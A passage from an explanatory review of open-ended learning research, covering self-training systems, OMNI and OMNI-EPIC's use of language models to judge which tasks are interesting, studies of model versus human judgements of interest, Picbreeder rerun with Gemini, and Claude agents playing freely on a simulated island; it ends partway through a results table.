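The weakness is the reward, which is highest when only half of the solver's attempts agree, and that is when a majority vote is least trustworthy. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that the share of correct labels in R-Zero, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round of training to 63% in the third. One of the researchers told the site that this was a fundamental problem for self-training systems. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports a drop from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images.

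Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that a question is worth learning from. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on images, argues that an uncertainty reward measures how confused the solver is, not whether answering would make it better at using tools. Schmidhuber made a similar point about curiosity in 1991, when he proposed rewarding improvement instead of error.

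Several successors from 2026 change the roles. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* no longer trains the challenger, but still takes its labels from the solver's own responses. *J-Zero* adds a judge, which evolves along with the challenger and the solver. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution* returns to computed answers. It first trains a parser, a model that turns images into structured descriptions. The parser describes each training image several times, and a visual checker tests every claim in each description, deducting a point for a false one, such as the wrong color for a mug. The parser then trains on the best descriptions. After this training, it describes images for a set of templates, which write questions and calculate the answers from its descriptions. The answers no longer depend on the solver's vote, but they can be only as accurate as the parser's descriptions, and the system can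 ask only the questions its templates allow.

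## OMNI, which asks a language model what is interesting

POET checks that a new course is learnable and unfamiliar, but it has no way to check whether the course is worth learning to cross. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) call the inability to judge this the Achilles heel of open-endedness research. Their team, which included both inventors of novelty search, proposed asking a foundation model, such as a language model, which tasks people would find worth learning next. They call a foundation model used this way a model of interestingness, and OMNI stands for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness".

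### Dull tasks that never run out

A reward for learning progress could keep a curious agent memorising a telephone directory, and a curriculum that chooses tasks by learning progress has the same weakness. For example, a household robot could spend years laying out cutlery in slightly different patterns because it improves at each one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that formulas for what is interesting keep failing because an optimiser finds trivial ways to score well on them. They cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Robots in the maze without outer walls, for instance, earned high novelty scores by driving off at slightly different angles. People often recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and they write a great deal about what excites or bores them. Zhang and colleagues expect a language model trained on that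 writing to have learned some of the same sense of what is interesting.

### From success rates to sampling weights

OMNI trains a single agent on many tasks and includes a description of the current task in the agent's observations. It controls only how often the agent practises each task. It starts from learning progress, measured here as the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task, which Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues had used to choose tasks in Minecraft.

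At regular intervals the program tests the agent on every task. If the agent succeeds with frequency t and random actions succeed with frequency t₀, the adjusted rate is p = (t − t₀)/(1 − t₀). An agent that succeeds 55% of the time where random actions succeed 10% of the time therefore has p = 0.5. The program keeps a running average of p, called p_recent, and a running average of that average, p_gradual, which lags behind. Learning progress is the gap between them after rescaling:

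LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

If p_gradual is 0.1 and p_recent is 0.2, the result is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 gives only about 0.015, so the agent practises most on tasks it has just begun to get right. The formula uses the absolute difference, so a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice.

The program then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones:

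1. It takes the task with the highest success rate that it has not yet sorted and adds it to the interesting set.
2. It gives the language model the interesting set, described as things the agent can do well, and asks which of the remaining tasks are interesting. Those the model rejects join the boring set.
3. It repeats both steps until it has sorted every task.

Suppose the agent is best at collecting wood. That task goes into the interesting set, and the language model filters out collecting two to ten pieces. The next task to enter might be placing a table, whereas without this filter it might have been collecting two pieces of wood.

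Finally, the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. If learning progress gave "collect 2 wood" a weight of 0.7 and "place table" a weight of 0.3, the new weights are 0.0007 and 0.3, and the agent practises placing the table 99.8% of the time.

### Results in three worlds

The main test used Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with hunger and monsters removed. Zhang and colleagues labelled the 15 tasks unrelated to survival as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that repeated an interesting one a set number of times, such as collecting seven pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks to represent things far beyond the agent's ability, and the program always recorded a success rate of zero for these. Each method had ten training runs of 100 million steps, and a task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at it at least 20% of the time.

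| How the program chose tasks | Learned, interesting and boring (of 105) | Learned, interesting only (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the language model (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Uniform sampling spent about nine in ten attempts on impossible tasks, which made up 1,023 of the 1,128. Learning progress mostly avoided those but kept returning to the boring tasks, which were repeats of others. OMNI hardly ever practised the boring tasks, yet it also learned more of them than learning progress did, roughly 68 against 46. An agent that has mastered the original task probably needs little extra training to do the repeats. The three methods ranked the same in a shorter test with hunger and monsters restored.

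BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions, such as opening a door and then picking up a ball. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to five instructions in a row, which made 1,364 tasks. Agents trained with uniform sampling learned one task, those trained with learning progress learned four, and those trained with OMNI learned eight. All three groups averaged below 1% success over the full set, because most tasks were too hard for any of them.

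AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen, has infinitely many possible tasks. GPT-4 proposed new ones during training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. When an agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but not yet pick up the apple, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. Agents learned 13 tasks with OMNI, two with learning progress and none with uniform sampling, this time with a pass mark of 60%. But the two comparison methods drew their tasks from a generator that strung together up to ten random conditions, and most of those tasks were too difficult. A fairer comparison would have had GPT-4 propose tasks that were learnable, whether or not they were interesting. Without one, the result mainly shows that GPT-4 proposes more feasible tasks than a random generator does.

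### What the labels decide

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the language model recognised interesting tasks by replacing it with an oracle, a hand-written list that gave interesting tasks a weight of 1 and boring ones 0.001. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both Crafter and BabyAI, and nearly all the differences were statistically insignificant.

However, the oracle contains the researchers' own labels, so the comparison measures agreement with those labels. The prompt also partly revealed the answer. For Crafter, it included three worked examples. In one, the agent could already collect wood, and the correct answers marked collecting one, two or three pieces as uninteresting. The 90 boring tasks follow the same pattern. In BabyAI, the oracle counted only single instructions as interesting, partly because the agents never got beyond them, so its labels also reflect what the agents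 could learn.

Few people would dispute the Crafter labels, since making an iron pickaxe is plainly a better thing to learn than collecting a seventh piece of wood. The gain does not depend entirely on the labels, because OMNI also learned more tasks when boring ones counted. The experiment is good evidence that skipping near-duplicates speeds up learning, but skipping them may not require a model of human interest. A control that ran for 30 million steps did as well as OMNI by turning each task description into a list of numbers, grouping similar lists and treating tasks in the same group as duplicates.

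The language model proved useful when the researchers added compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The grouping program treated many of these as new because their descriptions were longer and different, while the language model classed them as offering little to an agent that could do both parts. OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle.

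A more revealing test included tasks with different names but the same condition for success, such as "collect wood" and "gather wood". The language model labelled these synonyms boring, as most people would. But the agent started with no knowledge of English and had to learn each phrase separately, so the researchers labelled them interesting. OMNI learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone and well below the oracle's 389. When Zhang and colleagues added to the prompt that the agent saw synonyms as unrelated, OMNI learned 393.

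What people find interesting differed from what the learner needed, and a person had to notice the mismatch and correct the prompt. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 revised their own answers when shown that the agent's success rates differed between synonyms, so a later version might not need a person to do this.

### OMNI-EPIC writes the environment as well

OMNI could choose tasks only within a world that somebody had already built. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended it with environments programmed in code. Their system starts from three task descriptions and keeps an archive of every task it has tried, whether the agent learned it or failed. Each round has five steps:

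1. The program picks a task from the archive at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and has a language model propose a new one in words.
2. A language model writes the Python code for the task, including the simulated world, the reward function, the rules that end an attempt and a test of success. If the code fails to run, the model gets up to five chances to repair it.
3. A model of interestingness compares the new task with its closest relatives in the archive, and the program discards the task if the model finds it dull.
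4. A reinforcement learning agent trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier one.
5. The success test decides whether the agent has learned the task. If it has not, the language model revises the environment, and after a limited number of attempts the task enters the archive as a failure.

The filter in step 3 exists because the archive soon becomes too long for the model to read in full while inventing a task. Faldor and colleagues compare the procedure to a researcher who gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

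In a run of 200 rounds, the researchers skipped the training and assumed that every task could be learned, so the run shows only how varied the proposed tasks were. They included kicking a ball into a goal, pushing objects into containers, crossing moving platforms and fetching things from other rooms. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects, but many of the new ones did.

Five shorter runs did include training, with a simulated R2D2 robot that had six possible actions. In the run that the paper illustrates, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the filter rejected one. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system combined the two into one bridge, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot failed to cross a field of obstacles, the system produced a version with fewer of them.

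Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions, one without the archive and one with neither the request for interesting tasks nor the filter. To measure variety, they converted each task and its code into a list of numbers, reduced the lists to two dimensions and counted how many squares of a grid the tasks occupied. The full system's tasks occupied significantly more squares. They also adapted ANNECS, Enhanced POET's count of new environments created and solved, to count only tasks that a foundation model labeled interesting. That score rose throughout the runs and was highest for the full system.

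The grid is the better evidence because it does not depend on a judgement of what is interesting, whereas the extended count relies on one foundation model to confirm another's judgement. The evaluation included a study of 50 people, whose opinions on whether the robot had completed the task matched the success test 72.7% of the time. That figure does not measure whether people would have found the tasks interesting. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that they trained a separate agent for each task and did not test whether skills generalised.

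### Comparing models' judgements with people's

OMNI's premise is that foundation models share people's sense of what is interesting, and some of the best evidence on this comes from mathematics. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 online participants and 12 language models to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Each model's average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. The average ratings of a random half of the participants explained 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted the average opinion about as well as other people did. With only 18 problems, the 72% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 87%.

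The models were worse at reproducing the range of opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured roughly how far, on average, one group's ratings would have to move to match the other's distribution. Two halves of the human group differed by 9.5 points. The closest model, the small Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points away, and OpenAI's o3 was 21.9 points away. Pooling o3 with three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1 points.

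The models also tied interest to difficulty more closely than people did. Difficulty ratings explained 47% of the variation in interest ratings for the average person and at least 90% for the reasoning models. A model that judges this way would add little to a curriculum that already selects for difficulty. When people rated problems that models had written, no model's ratings correlated significantly with theirs. OMNI-EPIC depends on this kind of judgement, because a model writes its tasks.

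Ratings in a survey may differ from the choices people make in their work. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) used choices mathematicians recorded in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Its contributors list the main results of each file, and the library also has curated lists and named theorems. He compared a language model's ratings with a score built from measurable features, such as the proof's length relative to the statement and how many earlier results it builds on. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a theorem mathematicians singled out above one they did not. Random ranking would score 0.5.

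| How mathematicians singled out the theorem | Language model, shown the statement | Measured features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result of its file | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| On a curated list | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Known by a name | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

When the model could also read the proof, it matched the features and outperformed them on the curated lists. Gangloff attributes this to the model's knowledge of the results that textbooks and surveys treat as landmarks. The model did slightly better at picking out the main results of papers posted after its release, so it was not simply remembering particular papers.

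Gangloff's results partly support OMNI's claim that simple formulas miss something about what is interesting, since no single feature did as well as all of them together. But a weighted combination of the features, fitted to mathematicians' choices, did as well as a language model on most of the lists. Nobody has set a system to generate theorems that score highly on this combination, and by Goodhart's law the score would probably become a less reliable measure of interest if someone did. Zhang and colleagues expect the same problem with language models and suggest correcting them with regular human feedback.

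Two of Gangloff's harder tests gave weaker results. He had a language model write duller variants of 1,467 theorems, and the judge picked the original in 45% of cases, against 26% for a random choice. On new definitions, the judge predicted mathematicians' choices with a score of 0.549, barely above chance. How often later work used a definition was a better predictor, at 0.677, but that is unknown when the definition is new.

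Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tested measures of interestingness by using them to guide a search. Their program builds definitions and conjectures from a few basic concepts, and a short piece of code scores how interesting each one is to decide what to develop next. They counted how many of 180 ideas from an introductory number theory textbook the program rediscovered in a minute. Starting from basic arithmetic, it rediscovered 4.4 with random choices, an average of 6.5 with scoring programs that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt, and 8.6 with a hand-written rule that favoured concepts with few construction steps. Evolving the scoring programs over many rounds, with a language model proposing changes and the rediscovery count as fitness, raised the figure to between 22 and 24.

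In this experiment, GPT-4o had to write a formula for interest, whereas OMNI's model judges one task at a time. GPT-4o's poor result fits Zhang and colleagues' view that interest is hard to write down. The evolved measures did far better because their target was a textbook, which records what people found interesting. Even the best of them overrated the concept of equality and filled the theory with redundant statements.

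### A borrowed resource or a ceiling

On one reading, an open-ended system can use human taste to guide its search. People have spent centuries finding out which problems are worth attention, and an agent that starts from their conclusions avoids much wasted search. Asking a language model what is interesting worked in a crafting game, a grid world, a kitchen and a physics simulator, without anyone working out a new formula for each. Faldor and colleagues add that environments resembling ones in the training data would still be useful. They think a model that sees a growing archive of discoveries might also make sound judgements well beyond human experience, although they did not test this.

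On the other reading, human taste limits what the search can find. OMNI almost never practises tasks that the model finds boring, and OMNI-EPIC discards them. If such a task is valuable only for what it later makes possible, the filter removes a stepping stone, and the search faces the problem of deception again, misled by the model's opinion instead of by distance to the goal. The closest evidence for this worry is Gangloff's result on definitions, which are valued for what they enable and which the judge could barely rank. The narrow spread of the models' ratings adds to the worry. An idea that most people find dull may still attract a few who pursue it, whereas a single model applies one opinion to everything. Replacing Picbreeder's human users with models tests that difference more directly.

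The evidence that a language model's judgement of what is interesting helps the search is strongest where the judgement is easy, as with repeated tasks, or where people have written a great deal, as with established mathematics. The evidence that it limits the search is indirect, because neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC ran long enough to reach tasks that people had never considered. Until some system does, a cautious design would avoid treating the model's first judgement as final. Gangloff suggests that a program exploring mathematics could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by how much it later uses them.

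## Picbreeder with models in place of human users

OMNI uses one model to judge what is interesting, whereas Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, relied on the judgments of hundreds of people. The site ran from August 2007 until about 2016, and its records survive. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in place of the people, and compared the results.

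### How people bred pictures

A Picbreeder user saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received 15 mutated offspring. Users could repeat this as many times as they liked and then publish an image. Anyone else could branch from it by breeding from a copy, while the original stayed in the archive. No one set a goal for the site. Its ten most common tags included "Face", "Fish" and "Cool Pattern".

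Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that branching was a remedy for user fatigue, because people tend to give up after 10 to 20 generations. The average published image had about 20 generations behind it from its own session, but about 151 including its ancestors' sessions. By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 images, 88% of them branched from earlier ones. Stanley put the total at almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users in his 2014 talk, *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

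Each image is generated by a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. For each pixel, the network takes the coordinates x and y and the distance d from the centre, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Each node sums its weighted inputs and applies one of five functions: sine, cosine, a Gaussian (bell curve), an S-shaped curve, or the identity, which leaves its input unchanged.

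These functions favour patterns common in nature. A node that computes the bell curve e^(−x²) gives the same value, about 0.78, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5, so any later node that receives only this value and y will draw matching left and right halves. A sine node repeats its pattern and can draw stripes. A weak extra connection from x to the output makes one half slightly different from the other, as in most faces.

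Picbreeder mutated these networks with NEAT, the evolutionary method behind the maze robots. A mutation may change some weights, or add a node or a connection. If it adds a sine node after the bell curve, the new stripes are symmetrical because the bell curve is. The simplest starting networks had one hidden node and five connections, while the networks behind published images averaged about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

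Picbreeder's good pictures depended on its users' choices, not just on the encoding. When Secretan and colleagues had a program choose parents at random for about as many generations as users had spent, the images had structure but resembled nothing familiar.

### Making a discovery the target

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to re-evolve six images that people had bred on Picbreeder, this time as set targets. They kept Picbreeder's software but replaced the user with a fitness function that compared each candidate with the target pixel by pixel, including the changes between neighbouring pixels. A perfect match scored 1, and anything above 0.75 counted as a success. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15.

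| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations when successful | Functions in the network, original and re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 6 and 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 and 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 10 and 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 9 and – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 25 and – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 23 and – |

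The skull's line of descent took 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images in all. Each failed run examined 4.5 million.

Woolley and Stanley blame deception, the same problem as in the maze. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and people chose them for their own appeal. A search that scores images by their resemblance to a skull discards them. Woolley and Stanley think a more accurate comparison would make this worse, because it would penalise those ancestors more heavily. The successful runs added small pieces that each improved the match in one place, which would explain why their networks grew to two or three times the size of the originals.

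The fitness function did work when the researchers supplied the right structure for the simplest image and let evolution adjust only the five weights, with 19 of 20 runs succeeding. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this algorithm can produce these images and that resemblance is a poor guide to finding them.

Woolley and Stanley's experiment is weaker evidence against objectives in general. Its targets were images that Picbreeder users had already found, and those users would have been content with other images. Suppose 10,000 reachable images would please people and one of them is the skull. Finding any of the 10,000 is far easier than finding the skull, whatever the search method. Woolley and Stanley write that re-evolving the skull from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. They argue that the result to explain is Picbreeder's steady production of interesting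 images, of which the skull is one. That is reasonable, but then their experiment compares two different tasks, finding any interesting image and finding a particular one.

Gradient descent, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, can also reach the target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to reproduce the skull so closely that the two pictures look identical. They first had to rearrange the evolved network into regular layers, because gradient descent failed on the original layout. The failure in 2011 therefore came from combining a fixed target with random mutation in a growing network, not from the target alone.

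Kumar and colleagues do support the other half of the 2011 argument, that the route to a solution affects its quality. In the evolved network, the skull's symmetry appears in the early nodes and persists, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues connect this difference to the open-ended search, but the evolved network also grew node by node, while the trained one started at full size with random weights.

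### Replacing the users

Earle and colleagues kept the encoding, the mutations and the 15-image screen, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro do the choosing. Each session went as follows:

1. The model sees 100 images from the archive, made up of 20 each of the top-rated, the best new, the most branched, the latest and a random selection. It branches from one or starts afresh.
2. For 20 generations, it picks parents from 15 images. It can also change the strength of mutation and switch between colour and grey.
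3. It publishes one image with a title.

Once the archive held at least 100 images, a separate copy of the model rated a sample of its images on a scale of 1 to 5 after every five publications. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the team repeated each setting with six random seeds. For the human comparison, the team used 9,758 published images with their ancestry.

Unlike Picbreeder's users, the model received a goal, which was to "evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". The prompt also asked it to work in grey about 78% of the time and specified that colour images should make up 64% of the final archive. Earle and colleagues describe their system as having no explicit global objective, which is true of the selection procedure but not quite of the instructions.

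### Four ways to score an archive

Semantic recall measures how many familiar objects the archive depicts. The researchers took the names of 1,824 objects and found the closest image to each, using a model that places words and pictures in the same space, so that a picture of a car lies near the word "car". If the list had only three names and their best matches had similarities of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.07, the average would be 0.09. If the archive already contained a recognisable apple, a hundred more like it would not raise the score, but a first recognisable car would. The paper defines the measure as a sum of distances, which should make low scores better, but it treats high scores as better throughout, so the published numbers are presumably average similarities.

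Visual coverage measures how widely the images differ. The program picks 100 representatives, each as far as possible from those already picked, and then finds the smallest radius at which circles around them cover every image. For example, if four images lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 4 and 10, and the program picks two representatives starting with 0, the second is 10. The image at 4 is then the farthest from its nearest representative, so the radius is 4. Moving that image to 1.5 would reduce the radius to 1.5. Semantic coverage applies the same calculation to one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for each image.

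Tree balance is high when the branches in the family tree of published images are similar in size, and low when a few lines have most of the descendants.

| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Gemini, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
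| Gemini with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

With the default settings, the model depicted almost as many familiar things as people did, but its images were hardly more varied than those from random choices. A high tree balance score is not in itself a sign of success, because random choice scores highest by spreading its branches evenly.

### Favourites, noise and memory

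The default archives contained dozens of trivial variations on the same form, particularly shapes like foxes and fishbones. The family trees were also lopsided because the model kept branching from the same images. Earle and colleagues compare two lines of descent that ended in a car. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model's line took much smaller steps in meaning, from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car.

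The first remedy was to replace some of the model's selections with random ones. When each selection had a 25% chance of being replaced, visual coverage rose to 0.638 and semantic coverage to 0.717, with no loss of recall, though the images tended to be less sharp. When every selection was random and the model decided only where to branch and how to rate, recall fell to 0.082. Random selection did little to reduce the favouritism. Tree balance was 0.249 at the 25% setting and never rose above 0.303, so the pictures looked more different but still descended from much the same ancestors.

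By default the model could see the current step and the one before it. Showing it less or more than this made the results worse. Without the earlier step, it often published duplicates, and visual coverage fell to 0.527. With ten earlier steps in view, visual coverage was 0.512 and recall 0.079, no better than random choice on either measure, and several runs filled up with near-photographic images of soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suspect that the model was reinforcing its own earlier decisions.

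When the model could see the whole session, coverage recovered to about the default level and tree balance reached 0.350, close to the human figure. But only this setting's prompt included instructions to explain how the image differed from the most similar one in the archive and not to publish anything redundant or boring. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the memory from that of the instructions.

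### A thousand personalities

The third remedy was to give the model different characters. The team had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, write 1,000 traits, such as acting like a bored teenager or looking for the yellow of a lemon rind. Each session began with one trait drawn at random from a pool.

A pool of ten characters had slightly lower visual coverage than the default, at 0.605. Each character seems to have kept to its own small area of the archive, and one that was looking for the red of terracotta published a large set of nearly identical red squares. A pool of 100 had a recall of 0.089, matching the human archive, and a visual coverage of 0.659. A pool of 1,000 had the highest semantic coverage of any condition, including the human one. Earle and colleagues suggest that with so many characters, an agent rarely finds its own kind of image in the sample and has to start from somebody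 else's. Picbreeder's users often had to do the same.

Between 10% and 20% of the images in these archives were busy, mostly grey patterns that depict nothing, a defect the other settings lacked.

### When the scores and the pictures disagree

Earle and colleagues find the human archive clearly richer, with sharper images, more variety and bolder steps between publications. They also write that it leads on most of their measures, but this overstates their results, since it is the sole leader only on visual coverage. The 100-personality runs tie with it on recall, the 1,000-personality runs score slightly higher on semantic coverage (by less than the standard error), and random choice beats it on tree balance.

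The meaningless patterns probably explain part of this. Because of how the program picks representatives, an archive of 2,000 images needs only 101 that are all at least 0.7 apart to get a coverage score of 0.7. The other 1,899 could be copies of one another. If 10% to 20% of the archive is noise, those 200 to 400 images could set the score if they are far enough apart. The captions make this easier, because a model may describe the same meaningless pattern differently each time. Earle and colleagues suspect this and propose captioning each image repeatedly to see whether the descriptions agree. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since the personalities raised coverage without lowering recall.

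Recall has a different weakness in that its scores span a narrow range. Random choice, which yields mostly unrecognisable shapes, scores 0.080, and people, whose choices include the best work on the site, score 0.089. The gap is only 0.009, and the standard error of most settings is about 0.001. A single passable image of each object is enough for a good score. A striking abstract design adds nothing to the score unless it resembles an object on the list, although people liked such designs enough to tag them "Cool Pattern".

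None of the four scores measures whether anyone would want to look at the pictures or breed from them. The scores also rely mostly on models' judgement, through the shared space for words and pictures and through the captions. Gemini both chose the images and captioned them, so if it mistook a blob for a fox while breeding, the blob might count as a fox again in the scoring.

The claim that the human archive is richer also has little support. It rests on the researchers' own impression of sample images, and they call for studies with human judges. Showing people unlabelled images from both archives would test that impression. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that the measures detect repetition and unrecognisable images fairly well but cannot rank two archives that are both varied and partly recognisable.

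### Models, prompts or scale

Some of the evidence points to the models. In a comparison after 500 sessions, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older, less capable Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom shapes. Smaller Gemini models drifted towards busy patterns, and two Qwen models that the team ran locally ended up producing only these. The preference for a few ancestors also persisted at every noise level. That fits the survey of mathematics problems in the previous section, where models' ratings varied less than people's.

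But adding personalities to the prompt, with the same model, doubled tree balance from 0.235 to 0.476, a larger effect than any amount of noise or memory had. Much of the sameness in the default runs may come from asking one character the same question 2,000 times. The team also did not test a prompt without the instruction to depict familiar objects, and that instruction could be one reason the agents settled on foxes and cars.

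The human images are in order of publication, so the researchers could look at the human archive as it stood after 2,000 sessions. It already looked richer to them, so scale explains less of the difference than it might seem to. Session length may matter more. The models always had 20 generations, while human sessions had a median of 11 and the longest ran to 765. In early trials, agents that could decide when to publish did so quickly and repeatedly, often with minor variants of one picture. Longer runs are also expensive. Earle and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 images with full memory would cost $10,000, and they had already spent about $150,000 on Gemini. They have not yet combined their best settings in one run.

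The team also examined a skull that had emerged in a model-driven run and changed its network's weights one at a time. The picture changed smoothly and mostly remained a skull, unlike the copy that Kumar and colleagues had trained by gradient descent, but no single weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The model-bred network also grew node by node, so growth may account for some of the order inside the human-bred one. The human-bred network's precise controls may depend on better choices than the models made, or they may be peculiar to that one well-refined skull.

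The human archive is also the product of a single, atypical history. Secretan and colleagues report that their own team made 827 of the first 7,500 images, including those that seeded the site. One user published over 2,500 images, and ten users produced more than half of the top-rated ones. Much of Picbreeder's quality may therefore have come from a few enthusiasts who returned for years and learned what the networks could do. The models could not build up such experience, because each session started with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier ones. Earle and colleagues suggest training a model on its own breeding sessions to provide it, but have not tried this.

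## Language-model agents given no task

The models that replaced Picbreeder's users still had the goal of breeding images of familiar objects. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT gave a language model a body in a small simulated world and some files for keeping notes, but did not tell it what to do. The model receives no reward. Its weights never change, unlike those of models that write problems for their own training, so it has to record whatever it learns in the notes.

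### An island without a score

The agent, called Eko, is a commercial coding assistant connected to a simulated body. In the main experiment the assistant was Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. The island has raised platforms, including two high points named Peak and Spire, and its loose objects are twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent receives a text list of every object's name, position, size and colour, but no images. It can walk to a place, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects. If the rock hits something hard enough, new cubes appear, an effect the designers built in to see whether agents would find it.

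The agent starts with several text files. One, SOUL.md, describes it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Two others hold its memory, one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. The first message it receives is just "Begin". Whenever it ends its turn, a program replies, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour the program restores the island and clears the agent's conversation, so only the files carry over. Cloos and colleagues added this reset because agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops.

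| Model | Runs | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without SOUL.md | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 5 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 5 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 each | 10 |

Each agent had its own copy of the island and no contact with people, other agents or the internet.

### What the agents did

The thirteen Opus agents started from identical conditions and soon diverged. Agent 9 spent its fourth hour spelling its name in cubes. An hour later it threw the ring into the sea and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial to it. It then played basketball with the ring as a hoop, bowled with the rock as the ball, and later laid out constellations. Agent 12 never went onto a platform and instead drew figures on the ground, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. On waking, it read the list of shapes it had already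 made and chose one that was missing, so its notes worked much like the archive in novelty search.

Agent 10 took up juggling. A program it wrote reported 50 catches of each of two cubes in 2.4 seconds, but the agent noticed that a thrown cube takes about 2.6 seconds to come down. The program had been grabbing the cubes again just after releasing them. The agent withdrew the record, added a wait between throws and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

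The team watched replays and listed recurring activities. Opus 4.7 then read the transcripts, divided them into spans of at least five minutes and gave each span one of 25 labels for building, ground patterns, sport, climbing or experiments. Separate categories covered resting, work on the files and outages. The fixed list makes runs comparable but limits the variety the measure can detect, because an activity the researchers had not thought of would count only as "other".

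| Among the 13 Opus agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Recorded how to reach platforms by jumping and moving at once | 12 |
| Reached the top of the Spire | 8 |
| Recorded that throwing in mid-jump gives extra range | 7 |
| Stacked ten or more cubes in one column | 4 |

The agents running GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or editing files.

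Cloos and colleagues argue that much of this behaviour looks like play. They took four signs of play from theories about humans and animals: unnecessary rules invented by the player, returning to an activity in a changed form, make-believe, and goals held lightly. A language model searched the 30-hour runs that included SOUL.md for episodes showing at least one sign. Its instructions limited it to episodes with physical activity on the island, not just talk, and allowed it to report none.

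It found 682 episodes, an average of 38 per run for Opus, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. About a quarter (162) spanned more than one hour. In those, the agent must have picked up the activity again from its notes after at least one reset.

A second judge, Claude Opus 5, compared the first ten hours of the Opus runs with those of the smaller Claude models. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on each sign. These scores are totals over all episodes, so an agent with more episodes can score higher even if its episodes are no more playful than another agent's.

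### Tests on goals the agents had not practised

To test whether the agents had learned anything in the 30 hours, the team gave each of the 13 Opus agents an explicit goal and one hour on a fresh island. They compared these agents with 13 otherwise identical ones whose memory files held only the original templates. The test used four goals.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents without experience |
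|---|---|---|
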